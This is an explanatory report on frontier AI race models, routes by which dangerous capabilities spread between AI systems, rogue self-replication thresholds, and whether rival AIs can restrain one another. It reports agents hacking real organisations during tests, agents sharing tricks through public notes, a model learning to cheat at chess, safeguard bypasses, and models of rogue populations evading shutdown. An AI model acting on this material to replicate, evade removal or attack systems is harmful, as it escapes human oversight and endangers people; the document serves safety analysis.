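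*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies a race model to AI companies. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan borrows the assumption that three companies racing at full speed would finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. On the same assumptions, the risk would be 53% with two companies and 81% with four or five. A rule that set one pace for all three companies, chosen to maximise their joint profits, would lengthen the race to 69 months and reduce the risk to 6%. If the risk at full speed were 25%, such a rule would reduce it to about 4%. These figures follow from Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts, but coordination greatly reduces the risk in both cases.

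### When rivals hold one another back

In most of these models, firms have little chance to respond to one another, but real companies watch their competitors closely. A rival has the expertise to notice a false safety claim and a commercial reason to expose it. A reputation for safety can also help a firm win customers. Suppose the chance of winning in the small model depends on s(1 − s), speed multiplied by safety, instead of on speed alone. If a disaster is again no worse for a firm than losing, the risk falls from 33% to 25% with two firms, and from 44% to 31% with five. However, customers would have to know how safe a system is before it fails, which is difficult when failures are rare.

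Firms can also match each other's restraint. In the model of Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster can strike whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research. At full speed, a firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. Safety research advances at a fraction g of full speed. If the risk is constant once technology is ahead of safety, two cutoffs determine what happens:

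lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

Suppose α is 30% a year, β is 20%, and safety research advances at half speed. If the risk of disaster is below 5% a year, the firms race. If it is above 15%, they can hold each other to the safe pace, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between 5% and 15%, both outcomes are possible, so each firm's choice depends on how it expects the other to respond.

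Secrecy makes this restraint harder to maintain because a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices. Suppose the firms in the same example discount future profits by 15% a year. If the risk is 6% a year, they can sustain the safe pace only if each discovers the other's progress within about a year. If the risk is 10%, they can tolerate a delay of almost six years. But the model optimistically assumes that hidden systems do no harm before release. Information was harmful in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, but it helps here because firms can use it to respond to a rival that speeds up.

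Transparency works less well when firms don't trust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms, each of which may suspect that its rival would never stop. If this suspicion is strong enough, both continue until a disaster happens. At moderate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop.

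Competition can also make firms too cautious. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that some firms delay deployment to learn from their rivals' experiments. But it also finds that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike. Language models from different companies are already alike in that they make many of the same mistakes.

### What companies did in 2026

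At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training or releases if its safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said stopping alone would not help anyone if rivals carried on.

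Kaplan's reasoning is what the race models predict, but it probably goes too far. If one of Gan's three companies almost stopped its research into more capable AI, the other two would cut the share of computing power they use for such research from 50% to 35%. The risk would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. That is still a large benefit, although the company that held back would give its rivals a better chance of winning. Rivals may also respond to a small slowdown by speeding up if the prize for leading is small compared with what they would earn anyway.

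OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training on their own later that year, after both companies' agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in part of its training and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model after safety tests.

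These pauses show that companies sometimes stop after their own systems cause an accident, despite competition. They are weaker evidence that a company would stop for long, or before an accident. If ability doubles every four months, a two-week pause leaves a company about 8% behind where it would have been, but a six-month pause puts rivals that kept going ahead by a factor of 2.8.

In September, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together so that safety research and institutions could catch up. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon expressed support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Anthropic also committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and the news agency ANI reported that Altman had promised to do the same. His promise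 is some evidence that rivals can copy each other's caution, but outside evaluators don't necessarily slow a company down, even though they make it easier to check.

Critics warn that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies from new competitors. But these companies might also want common rules because they would ease the pressure to cut corners. A company's public support for a slowdown is therefore weak evidence of its motives, and its behaviour when a rival breaks the rules would be better evidence.

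On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal safety controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties or limit on speed. Gan therefore expects it to reduce the danger only by making companies put more effort into safety. In Gan's model, raising every company's share of computing power for safety from 5% to 25% lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%, because companies respond by racing faster, which offsets part of the benefit. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the risk to about 4%.

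Without such a rule, the race in Gan's model slows only if every company immediately publishes its discoveries about building more capable AI, so that nobody can get ahead. But foreign rivals, which the model leaves out, could also use those discoveries.

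## How dangerous capabilities spread through a population of AI systems

An ability that only one AI system has at first can still endanger everyone if other systems acquire it. Suppose an agent discovers how to break into hospital computers. Somebody may publish or steal the model it runs on. Another developer may train a model to imitate its answers. The agent may tell other agents what it has found, or start more agents like itself on the computers it has broken into. These routes carry different things at different speeds, so a measure that blocks one may not affect the others.

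| Route | What passes on | How fast | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release or theft of a model | Everything the model can do | Hours | Good security beforehand, very little afterwards |
| Imitation | Part of the model's abilities, and sometimes its habits | Probably days to months | Limited access, hidden reasoning, differences between models |
| Sharing between running agents | Facts, methods and opinions | Seconds to minutes | Keeping agents apart, deleting their records |
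| Growth in the number of agents | The same abilities in more places | Unknown | Scarce computing power, fast removal |

### Release and theft

Copying a model passes on everything it can do, including abilities that nobody has noticed yet. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer that in a little over two hours. A company can slow a thief by limiting how much data may leave its computers. At a limit of ten gigabytes a day, the same theft would take 100 days, which gives the security team far more time to notice.

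Monitoring outgoing data can also reveal other problems. In July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual transfers leaving its research systems during a test of AI agents' hacking skills. The agents were acting against real people and organisations outside the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it.

A government that steals a model has reasons not to share it, but potential victims may not know they need to prepare. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives the model to everyone, including people who defend computers, and nobody can take it back. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that users of open-weight models can cheaply remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and can switch off any separate monitoring. The developer can't fix flaws in copies that other people run.

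Companies that keep their weights private can do more to prevent misuse, but AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested. Bypassing them for requests about biological weapons and similar misuse took ten minutes of expert work on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

Keeping a dangerous model private mostly delays the spread of its abilities, because the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly. AISI calls this delay an *adaptation buffer*, the period between defenders learning of an ability and attackers being able to use it in practice. The buffer may be short, since the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

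### Imitation

A developer without access to a model's weights can still copy part of what the model does through *distillation*, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a more capable teacher. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) explains that this can make a small, cheap model perform well without the cost of training from scratch. It also cites Anthropic and OpenAI on the use of distillation to extract abilities without permission.

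Companies can hide the teacher's reasoning, alter its outputs to make them less useful for training, or add statistical watermarks that help identify a copy later. These defences are still at an early stage, and answers detailed enough to help a paying customer are often detailed enough to teach a student. Hiding the reasoning blocks standard distillation methods, but *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) offers methods that need only the teacher's actions, such as which tools it used to complete a customer's request.

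An AI model trained to imitate another may gain a dangerous ability even if the teacher model never displays it. A student model that learns programming from a million harmless answers may also become better at finding security flaws, but it may not learn the teacher's refusal to attack anyone.

AI agents could also help people copy a system they have no access to. Some developers of biological AI tools publish only part of their methods, sometimes to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether coding agents can reconstruct such tools from limited public information. The better agents are at this, the less withholding a tool protects people.

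### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Imitation can pass on traits that appear nowhere in the training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and then have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal.

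In the 2025 experiments, preferences passed between models built on the same base model but not, for instance, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason why a shared starting point could matter. Suppose the teacher starts as a copy of the student, and its weights then shift slightly. The shift slightly affects all of the teacher's outputs. Under suitable conditions, training the student to reproduce those outputs moves its weights in a similar direction, whatever the outputs are about.

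Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much the similarity matters. They trained small language models on numbers generated by teacher models with a favourite animal, and compared these students with control students taught by unbiased teachers. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the animal, and how much that probability typically rose among those students. Most of the models are Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

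| Student compared with teacher | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

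In this experiment, sharing a base model with the student greatly helped a teacher pass on its preference, but it wasn't necessary. The advantage was less consistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word instead of from finished text. With this method, in 13 of 30 pairs of different models, the teacher passed on more of its preference than a teacher built on the student's own base model did. An outsider who imitates a closed model usually sees little more than text, while a company that distils its own models has the full probabilities. Differences between models therefore probably limit this spread more between rival companies than within one.

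Inspecting the data may not reveal such a trait. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number, so their order contained no hidden message. Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% as much of the preference.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that abilities, like preferences, can pass from one model to another through unrelated training data. They trained a teacher to count letters, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. A student with the same base model, trained only on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, reached 59.8%. A student from another family, Nemotron, stayed at 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although it reached 80.9% when the researchers taught it the task directly. In another experiment, students learned from lists of numbers from a teacher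 steered to cheat at computer chess. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

Nief and colleagues doubt that this is a reliable way for traits to spread. In their tests, the effect depended on the settings of LoRA, a method that saves compute by training only a small addition to a model, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on context. One student model that learned a preference for wolves under the standard instructions for Qwen models mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under those instructions, but in only 13% without any instructions. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when they trained a whole Pythia model, so LoRA can't be the full explanation.

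Dubiński and colleagues present their results only as proof that such transfer is possible, and nobody has established how much it matters in commercial training. But experiments with finished text fairly consistently show that training on a model's output affects a closely related model more than an unrelated one. This gives monocultures a further disadvantage, because similar models may pass on hidden flaws more easily, in addition to sharing the flaws they started with.

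### Sharing between running agents

Agents can pass on a discovery without anyone training a model. If one agent learns a trick, and every agent that knows it tells one new agent each minute, about a thousand agents will know it after ten minutes. If the agents share a message board, as those in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face did, one agent can tell all the others with a single post.

Agents can also find one another's messages on the public internet. In AISI's test that month, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* (Moon, 2026) reports that one agent left public notes that other agents found and followed.

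Sharing a trick this way gives agents new information but doesn't change their weights. An operator can therefore remove it by restarting the agents and deleting their records, as long as no copy survives elsewhere. But if a developer later trains a model on text that contains the trick, it may become a lasting part of that model.

Opinions can spread between agents too. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers added agents with fixed opinions to groups of 50 ordinary agents. When there were enough fixed-opinion agents, the group adopted their view and kept it after the researchers removed them. The ordinary agents still behaved as intended when tested alone. Removing only the agents that caused a problem may therefore not fix it.

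Limiting contact between agents doesn't always help. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) cites a proof by the economist Glenn Ellison that an inferior strategy can spread very quickly when players interact mainly with their neighbours. This can happen when it is the safer choice for a player who is unsure what others will do.

Good behaviour can also spread between agents. In the experiments in *You Only Align Once* (2026), agents trained to cooperate made untrained ones more cooperative by arguing their case before group votes and dealing reliably with trading partners. Training worked better than instructions. A small model that had learned cooperation from a teacher model spread more of it than the teacher did when the researchers only told the teacher to cooperate. Preventing all contact between agents would therefore also rule out this possible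 remedy.

### How cooperation could make a population grow

Agents that add more agents to a population make its existing abilities harder to remove, though they don't create new ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *rogue replication* for agents copying themselves, obtaining computing power and evading shutdown, so that the population keeps running without anyone's permission.

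Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask when such a population would grow. New agents might run on stolen accounts or on hijacked computers, or they might be existing agents that the population recruits. Suppose that each agent makes one attempt per round to add others and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ agents on average, and a fraction μ of the existing agents disappears each round, for example because somebody shuts them down. A population of N agents is then expected to change by:

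change per round = N(κq − μ)

The population grows only if the success rate q is greater than μ/κ, where μ is the fraction of agents lost each round and κ is the number of agents each success adds. If a fifth of the agents disappear each round and each success adds one agent, the break-even success rate is 20%. A thousand agents that succeed 10% of the time would gain 100 members and lose 200 in a round. A million such agents would shrink at the same rate, so without cooperation there is no population size above which growth begins.

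Cooperation can change this, as ecologists have seen in animals. In 1932, Warder Clyde Allee and E. S. Bowen reported that goldfish in water containing toxic colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. An *Allee effect* occurs when individuals do better in a larger population. If the effect is strong, a population shrinks if it is below a critical size and grows if it is above it. For example, fish in a badly depleted stock may have trouble finding mates, so the stock can keep shrinking.

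Suppose now that all N agents work together on one attempt per round, such as breaking into a data centre. If they succeed, each agent can start κ new ones. The fixed success rate q gives way to p(N), which depends on the size of the population:

change per round = N(κp(N) − μ)

To estimate p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching one step deeper multiplies the number of paths, and therefore the work, by the number of choices at each step. They assume that every extra step solves the same fraction of the cases that still fail, and that twice as many agents do twice as much useful work. The chance of failure then falls slowly as the population grows:

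1 − p(N) = (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a test group of N₀ agents, and β is the *collaboration gain*, which measures how much extra agents help. Doubling the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β). If β is 0.035, going from 16 agents to 32 reduces the chance of failure only from 90% to 87.8%. The critical population is the one at which the success rate reaches the break-even rate c:

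critical population = N₀ × ((1 − p₀)/(1 − c))^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the break-even rate is 20%, and the collaboration gain is 0.035. The critical population is 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463 agents. If individual agents are equally capable at every population size and each success doubles the population before losses, a population of 16 would shrink by an average of 10% per round, while a population of 1,000 would grow by about 2% and one of 10,000 by about 8%.

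Small changes in the inputs can change the critical population a lot, because the formula raises a ratio to the power of 1/β, which is about 29 here. If defenders removed agents faster, raising the break-even rate to 30%, the critical population would be about 21,000. If the break-even rate stayed at 20% but a better model let 16 agents succeed 15% of the time, the critical population would be only about 90.

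| Collaboration gain | Critical population if break-even is 20% | Critical population if break-even is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 1,780 | 370,000 |
| 0.035 | 463 | 21,000 |
| 0.069 | 88 | 610 |

The lowest and highest gains in the table come from curves that Crawley and Tanaka fitted to published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test measured whether groups of agents could exploit known software flaws, and the fitted gain varied with how much reasoning the agents did.

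The critical population also describes only the average outcome, and a smaller population could grow past it by luck. If a success doubles the population and a fifth of the old agents disappear each round, 300 agents have a 19% chance of growing to 540 in a single round, but 500 agents have an 80% chance of falling to 400. A company that ran slightly fewer agents than the critical population would therefore not be safe.

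### What could move or remove the threshold

Crawley and Tanaka offer their model as a way to think about the problem, not as a forecast. One of its stated assumptions is that resources never run short. In reality, the easiest computers to hijack would probably be taken first, so each success would add fewer agents as the population grew. If successes added half as many agents, the break-even rate in the example would double to 40%, and a population would need about 1.7 million members to reach it. Scarcity could therefore stop growth that had already begun, as it does in the ecologists' model of competing species.

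Another assumption is that agents disappear at the same rate in a small population as in a large one. A large population would probably attract more attention and so lose agents faster. But it might also overwhelm the people trying to remove it, or use some of its members as lookouts. It is therefore unclear in which direction the assumption skews the results.

Larger groups may also waste effort. Crawley and Tanaka tried three alternatives to the assumption that work grows in proportion to numbers:

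- If work grows more slowly than the population, in a typical case, the critical population rises from 463 to 1,714.
- If work levels off because a shared channel becomes a bottleneck, the critical population is about 550, but it exists only if the collaboration gain is above 0.026.
- If extra agents eventually get in one another's way, the population grows only while it has between about 760 and 2,610 members.

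These limits matter less if agents can split into independent groups whenever they become too numerous.

The most important gap is that nobody has published measurements of how the chance of adding agents changes with group size. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem in 2026, but its published results on hacking tasks stop at groups of 16. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their curves to groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents, and many other curves would pass near those three points. Another team found that success at reproducing software rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024. This supports the general shape of the curve, but the task was different.

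The model is still a good reason not to conclude from a test of 16 agents that 10,000 are safe. Crawley and Tanaka recommend that companies increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and measure how their hacking ability changes. Companies would have to repeat the measurements for every new generation of AI models, because more capable models lower the critical population.

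### What tests of self-replication have found

AISI uses a benchmark called RepliBench to test models on tasks that represent parts of self-replication. On 11 of the benchmark's 20 tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves on new computers and staying there.

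To replicate, an agent would have to complete every stage without anyone stopping it. If it had an independent 60% chance of success at each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI judged that the models it had tested were unlikely to replicate in real conditions. Agents have since carried out real cyberattacks, so results from 2025 may understate what current models can do.

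These scores can't be used in Crawley and Tanaka's formula because they measure single models on simplified tasks, not groups trying to expand. As AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out, even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try.

### Which arrangement slows the spread most

Dangerous capabilities have the fewest routes to spread when there is a single dominant system with good security. Its owner has one set of weights to protect, can refuse to sell access to imitators, and can order every agent to stop. But if the system itself misbehaves, its agents can easily share discoveries, and the owner may already be running more of them than the critical population. This arrangement is therefore less reassuring to someone who trusts the owner's controls less than the outside world's defences.

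If thousands of agents run the same model but separate owners hold copies of it, a trick that works for one agent will probably work for most of the others, and nobody will have the central control needed to switch them all off.

A few rival companies give thieves several targets, and only one company needs to be careless for a theft to succeed. Rivals also have a commercial reason to imitate one another. Differences in their models' starting points may stop some hidden traits from spreading, but not abilities that one model can learn from another's ordinary answers.

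Dangerous capabilities have the most routes to spread in a large and varied population, since more developers can publish, lose or copy a dangerous model. But variety also hinders the spread. Suppose that every affected agent passes a harmful trick to one randomly chosen agent each minute, and operators then reset some of the affected agents. If all agents run the same model, operators must reset at least half of the affected agents each minute to stop the spread. If the trick works on only one of four equally common models, resetting a fifth is enough. Variety helps less when a trick works on models from different companies, as tricks often do.

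A variety of models gives less protection against agents that bring their own. A rogue population that hijacks computers can install the same open-weight model on all of them, whatever ran there before. Stopping it would depend on how quickly the owners of those computers removed the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that organisations cap the number of agents they run and the money those agents can spend. But once a population has spread across many organisations, no single party can shut it down. In Crawley and Tanaka's example, raising the critical population from 463 to 21,000 would require losses across the whole population to rise from 20% to 30% per round. A few owners who left their machines infected could therefore undo much of the others' work.

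## Whether AI systems can keep one another in check

Once a dangerous AI system escapes its owner's control, people may have to rely on other AI systems to stop it. Many supporters of a multipolar world expect this to work. A world of many AIs might contain some that could restrain the others, but no other system would be strong enough to restrain a single dominant AI.

AI systems could detect and report a rival's misconduct, defend the targets of its attacks, or deter it by threatening to retaliate together. Detection requires the least capability, since a small model with access to a company's accounts may notice a fraud committed by a much larger one. Defending a hospital's computers against the larger model usually takes comparable skill and computing power. Deterrence works only if the attacker or its owner has something to lose and expects the others to act together.

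### The case for mutual accountability

Naam expects safety in a world with many AIs to come from checks and balances, as it does in a democracy. He argues that the fear of concentrated power rests on more than a century of history, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments, so the burden of proof falls on people who want to confine powerful AI to a few hands. A commenter on his essay objected that diversity isn't automatically good, and gave the example of a world with a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

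In an interview, Naam rejects the comparison of AI to nuclear weapons and compares it instead to the printing press, the internet and the mobile phone. He would like AI developers to have their AIs check one another. Whether AI is more like a printing press or a weapon depends partly on how easily people can defend themselves against what it can do.

The physicist and novelist David Brin makes a more detailed proposal in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. He argues that only accountability has ever limited the abuse of power, and that this accountability came from rivalry under rules, between companies, scientists or opposing lawyers. He expects that people will soon be too slow to follow what AIs do, so other AIs must monitor them. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) criticizes nearly everyone for imagining AI as a corporate slave, an ever-spreading blob or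 a single all-powerful machine. He thinks nobody could hold any of these to account, so he wants AIs to be separate individuals of roughly equal strength.

In Brin's scheme, every highly capable AI that wants to be trusted would keep a registered core, or "soul kernel", in a specific piece of hardware, though it could do most of its work elsewhere. Customers and other AIs would check this core before doing business with the AI, and refuse to deal with any AI that had none. Less capable AIs would need an AI with a registered core to vouch for them. AIs that exposed misconduct would earn rewards such as extra memory or processing power. The scheme doesn't require anyone to list all forbidden behaviour in advance, and the watchers could improve as fast as the systems they watch.

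A refusal to do business would hurt an AI that needs customers, but it would do little to agents that run on hijacked computers. Rewards could also produce many false accusations. If one agent in a thousand misbehaves, and a checker catches 90% of the guilty but also accuses 1% of the innocent, then among 10,000 agents it would correctly accuse nine and wrongly accuse about 100. Paying only for proven accusations would help, but someone would have to judge the proof. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a short article for the magazine Reason, Brin compares rival AIs to opposing lawyers, but lawyers argue before a judge, and the police can enforce the verdict. Brin deliberately leaves the court procedure for AIs open and says he doesn't know whether his scheme would work.

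Rewarding AI systems with computing power could also undermine the equality that Brin wants. If every reward gave a system 5% more computing power, a system that earned 15 more rewards than its rivals would have about twice as much as each of them.

A single dominant company could also run checkers, perhaps built on several different designs, but it could switch them off when their findings were inconvenient. It couldn't do that to a rival's checkers. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that one organisation will typically spend less on testing its AI for deception than a whole ecosystem would, and that the public has often found problems in released models that the developers' own testers had missed. That is a good argument for outside testing, although testing after release may catch a dangerous flaw too late.

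### How strong a united defence must be

Suppose an attacker has a share s of all AI capability, and everybody else unites against it. Let k be the offence advantage, the number of units of defence that one unit of attack can overcome. The attacker wins if ks is greater than 1 − s, which means that it needs a share of:

s > 1/(1 + k)

If the defenders are split into m equal groups that don't help one another, the attacker can take on one group at a time, and the share it needs falls to:

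s > 1/(1 + mk)

| Offence advantage k | Share needed against united defenders | Share needed against four separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 (defence is easier) | 80% | 50% |
| 1 (neither is easier) | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 5.9% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.25% |

Division can be even more dangerous than the table shows. If k is 1, an attacker with slightly more than 20% can defeat one of the four groups. If it then takes over that group's computers, it has about 40%, and a second victory brings it to about 60%. By then the two remaining groups couldn't stop it even if they joined forces.

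The formula also gives the number of equally strong systems needed for mutual defence. One of n equal systems has a share of 1/n, so the rest can stop it only if n is greater than 1 + k. With three equal companies, two could restrain the third only if k is below 2. The same limit applies to a leader twice as capable as each of four followers, because it also has a third of the total capability.

When k is very high, even a large population gives little protection. With a thousand equal systems and a k of 99, no single system could defeat the rest, but eleven acting together could.

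This is only an illustration, since real capabilities don't simply add up and k may change during an attack. The threshold also applies only to an attacker that wants to defeat everyone. An attacker that only wants to kill people or destroy records needs to get through just once, which may take a much smaller share.

### Offence and defence in computing and biology

The value of k depends on the kind of attack. The usual tests of hacking ability measure how often a model breaks into a system but not how much it would have cost to keep the model out, so they don't measure k.

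In computing, a defender who guards a thousand different programs has the same problem as divided defenders, because an attacker can concentrate on one. But a defender who finds a flaw can fix it once and send the fix to every user. This supports Naam's view that software defence will be stronger than attack in the long run. He also expects break-ins to get worse in the near term, because attackers adapt to new tools faster than defenders do.

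Fixes take time to reach everyone. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a serious flaw in Windows. Two months later, the WannaCry attack exploited that flaw on computers whose owners hadn't installed the fix, including many in British hospitals.

Giving defenders early access to a strong model could help them catch up. Suppose they get it four months before attackers have anything as good, which is about the average lag of open-weight models in 2026, and it immediately finds 1,000 serious flaws. If organisations fix half of the remaining flaws each month, about 60 are left when attackers get a comparable model, compared with about 660 if they fix only a tenth each month. The value of a head start therefore depends heavily on how fast people make repairs, which a better model may not change much.

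Attackers can also shorten the head start by misusing the defenders' own tools. According to Naam, many current attacks come from people who trick closed commercial models into ignoring their safeguards, not from open-weight models. A company can respond by giving its strongest model only to a few trusted defenders, but then a small hospital or water company may not get it. Stricter safeguards have a similar drawback, because a model that refuses every request about hacking won't help people test their own networks.

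Naam concludes that broad access is the best way to help defenders secure their own sites. The evidence on both sides is mostly incidents and expert opinion. A more convincing test would compare break-ins at organisations that received a strong model early with break-ins at similar ones that didn't.

k is probably much higher in biology than in computing. A pathogen copies itself, so a small group that released one could force billions of people to defend themselves. AI might design a vaccine within days, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to patients. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, but Britain didn't begin vaccinating the public until December, by which time well over a million people worldwide had died.

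Defenders have a better chance before a pathogen spreads. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse suspicious orders, for example, but one careless supplier is enough to defeat this safeguard. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* itself lists the spread of AI-enhanced biotechnology among the main risks of a multipolar world. Rival AIs are therefore a much more promising defence against hackers than against biological attacks.

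### Deterrence by joint retaliation

Deterrence might help where defence is weak, because it is supposed to prevent the attack from happening. Suppose an attacker would gain G from an attack and lose L if the others retaliated. They identify the attacker with probability d, and then retaliate together with probability j. The threat deters the attacker if:

d × j × L > G

If the loss is three times the gain, and d and j are both 80%, the expected loss is 1.9 times the gain, so the attack isn't worthwhile. If d and j are both 50%, the expected loss is three-quarters of the gain, so the attack is worthwhile.

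Agents can attack from hijacked computers, which makes them hard to identify. Joint retaliation may also fail because each rival would prefer to leave the burden to the others. Deleting a few agents does little harm to a system that runs as thousands of copies, so a threat of retaliation would have to target its owner's money, chips or customers. A rogue population without an owner might have none of these.

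Deterrence is least useful against an attacker that expects to win completely, since nobody would then be left to retaliate. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* warns that rival powers may attack a project first if they believe it is about to take control of the world, so trying to prevent such a victory could itself start a war.

### The King's College London study

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), a PNAS Nexus study led from King's College London, offers a mathematical argument and an experiment in support of the idea that AI systems can restrain one another. In it, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general AI cannot be perfectly aligned with human values, so they recommend a varied population of AIs with different objectives, which they call "agentic neurodivergence". These AIs would compete and cooperate with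 one another and counterbalance any system that became harmful, according to King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026).

In the experiment, AI models debated ten ethical questions, such as whether people should have a right to assisted dying and whether a world government should manage threats like climate change. One group consisted of models that the researchers class as proprietary, and the other of open models. According to the paper's *Supplementary Information*, the agents' roles included putting humans first, balancing ecology with the economy, and maximising efficiency. A human expert acted as a provocateur in the proprietary group, trying to change the others' opinions, and two AI models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, did the same in the open group. A debate ended after 50 comments, after 45 minutes, or when the agents began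 to repeat themselves.

The researchers analysed 1,029 comments. They used software to group comments with similar meanings and to calculate an opinion stability index, which weights changes in meaning at 40% and changes in emotional tone and text complexity at 30% each. The proprietary group's comments formed at most five clusters of meaning, while the open group's formed more than twelve. The open models also appeared to change their opinions more often. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret this variety as a source of resilience.

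These results are weak evidence that AIs could restrain a powerful agent. The agents only exchanged comments, and none had to protect a computer network or stop another agent from seizing one. The researchers did not measure whether the more varied group prevented more harm. The models were also old by 2026 standards (the proprietary group included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and one of them, TinyLlama, has only 1.1 billion parameters.

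Even as a measure of opinions, the index is doubtful. It can fall when an agent follows a long, cheerful comment with a short, gloomy one, although the agent still supports the same policy. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), a longer preprint of the study, reports that the researchers judged whether an opinion had changed by using a threshold set half the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores) below each debate's median score. If the scores are symmetrical around the median, a quarter of them fall below that threshold however firm the agents' opinions are. The researchers limited the threshold to values between 0.3 and 0.7, which reduces this problem in very stable debates.

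The groups aren't directly comparable either, because one had a single human provocateur and the other had two AI provocateurs, whose own comments added to the variety. The researchers also put Meta's LLaMA in the proprietary group, although Meta publishes its weights.

An AI that others can easily talk out of a harmful plan may be just as easy to talk into one. Two of the open models, qwen and dolphin-phi, often agreed with the provocateurs. King's College London says the commercial models' rigidity made them harder to correct if they were already off course. That is plausible, but the experiment tested whether provocateurs could push models towards extreme positions, not whether a harmful commercial model could be corrected.

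### What the impossibility proof supports

The mathematical argument relies on Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The *Supplementary Information* describes an AI agent that runs some program M and settles on a constant answer if M stops, but keeps changing its answers if M never stops. A method that could always determine whether such an agent would settle could also determine whether M would stop, so no method can work for every possible agent.

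People can still prove that a particular system has a particular property. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes how engineers proved mathematically that seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), keeps the programs running on it isolated from one another. Developers can also limit what an unpredictable agent can do. If a bank requires a person's signature for every payment, even an agent whose reasoning nobody can predict can't empty the account by itself, though it might forge the signature or trick the person into signing.

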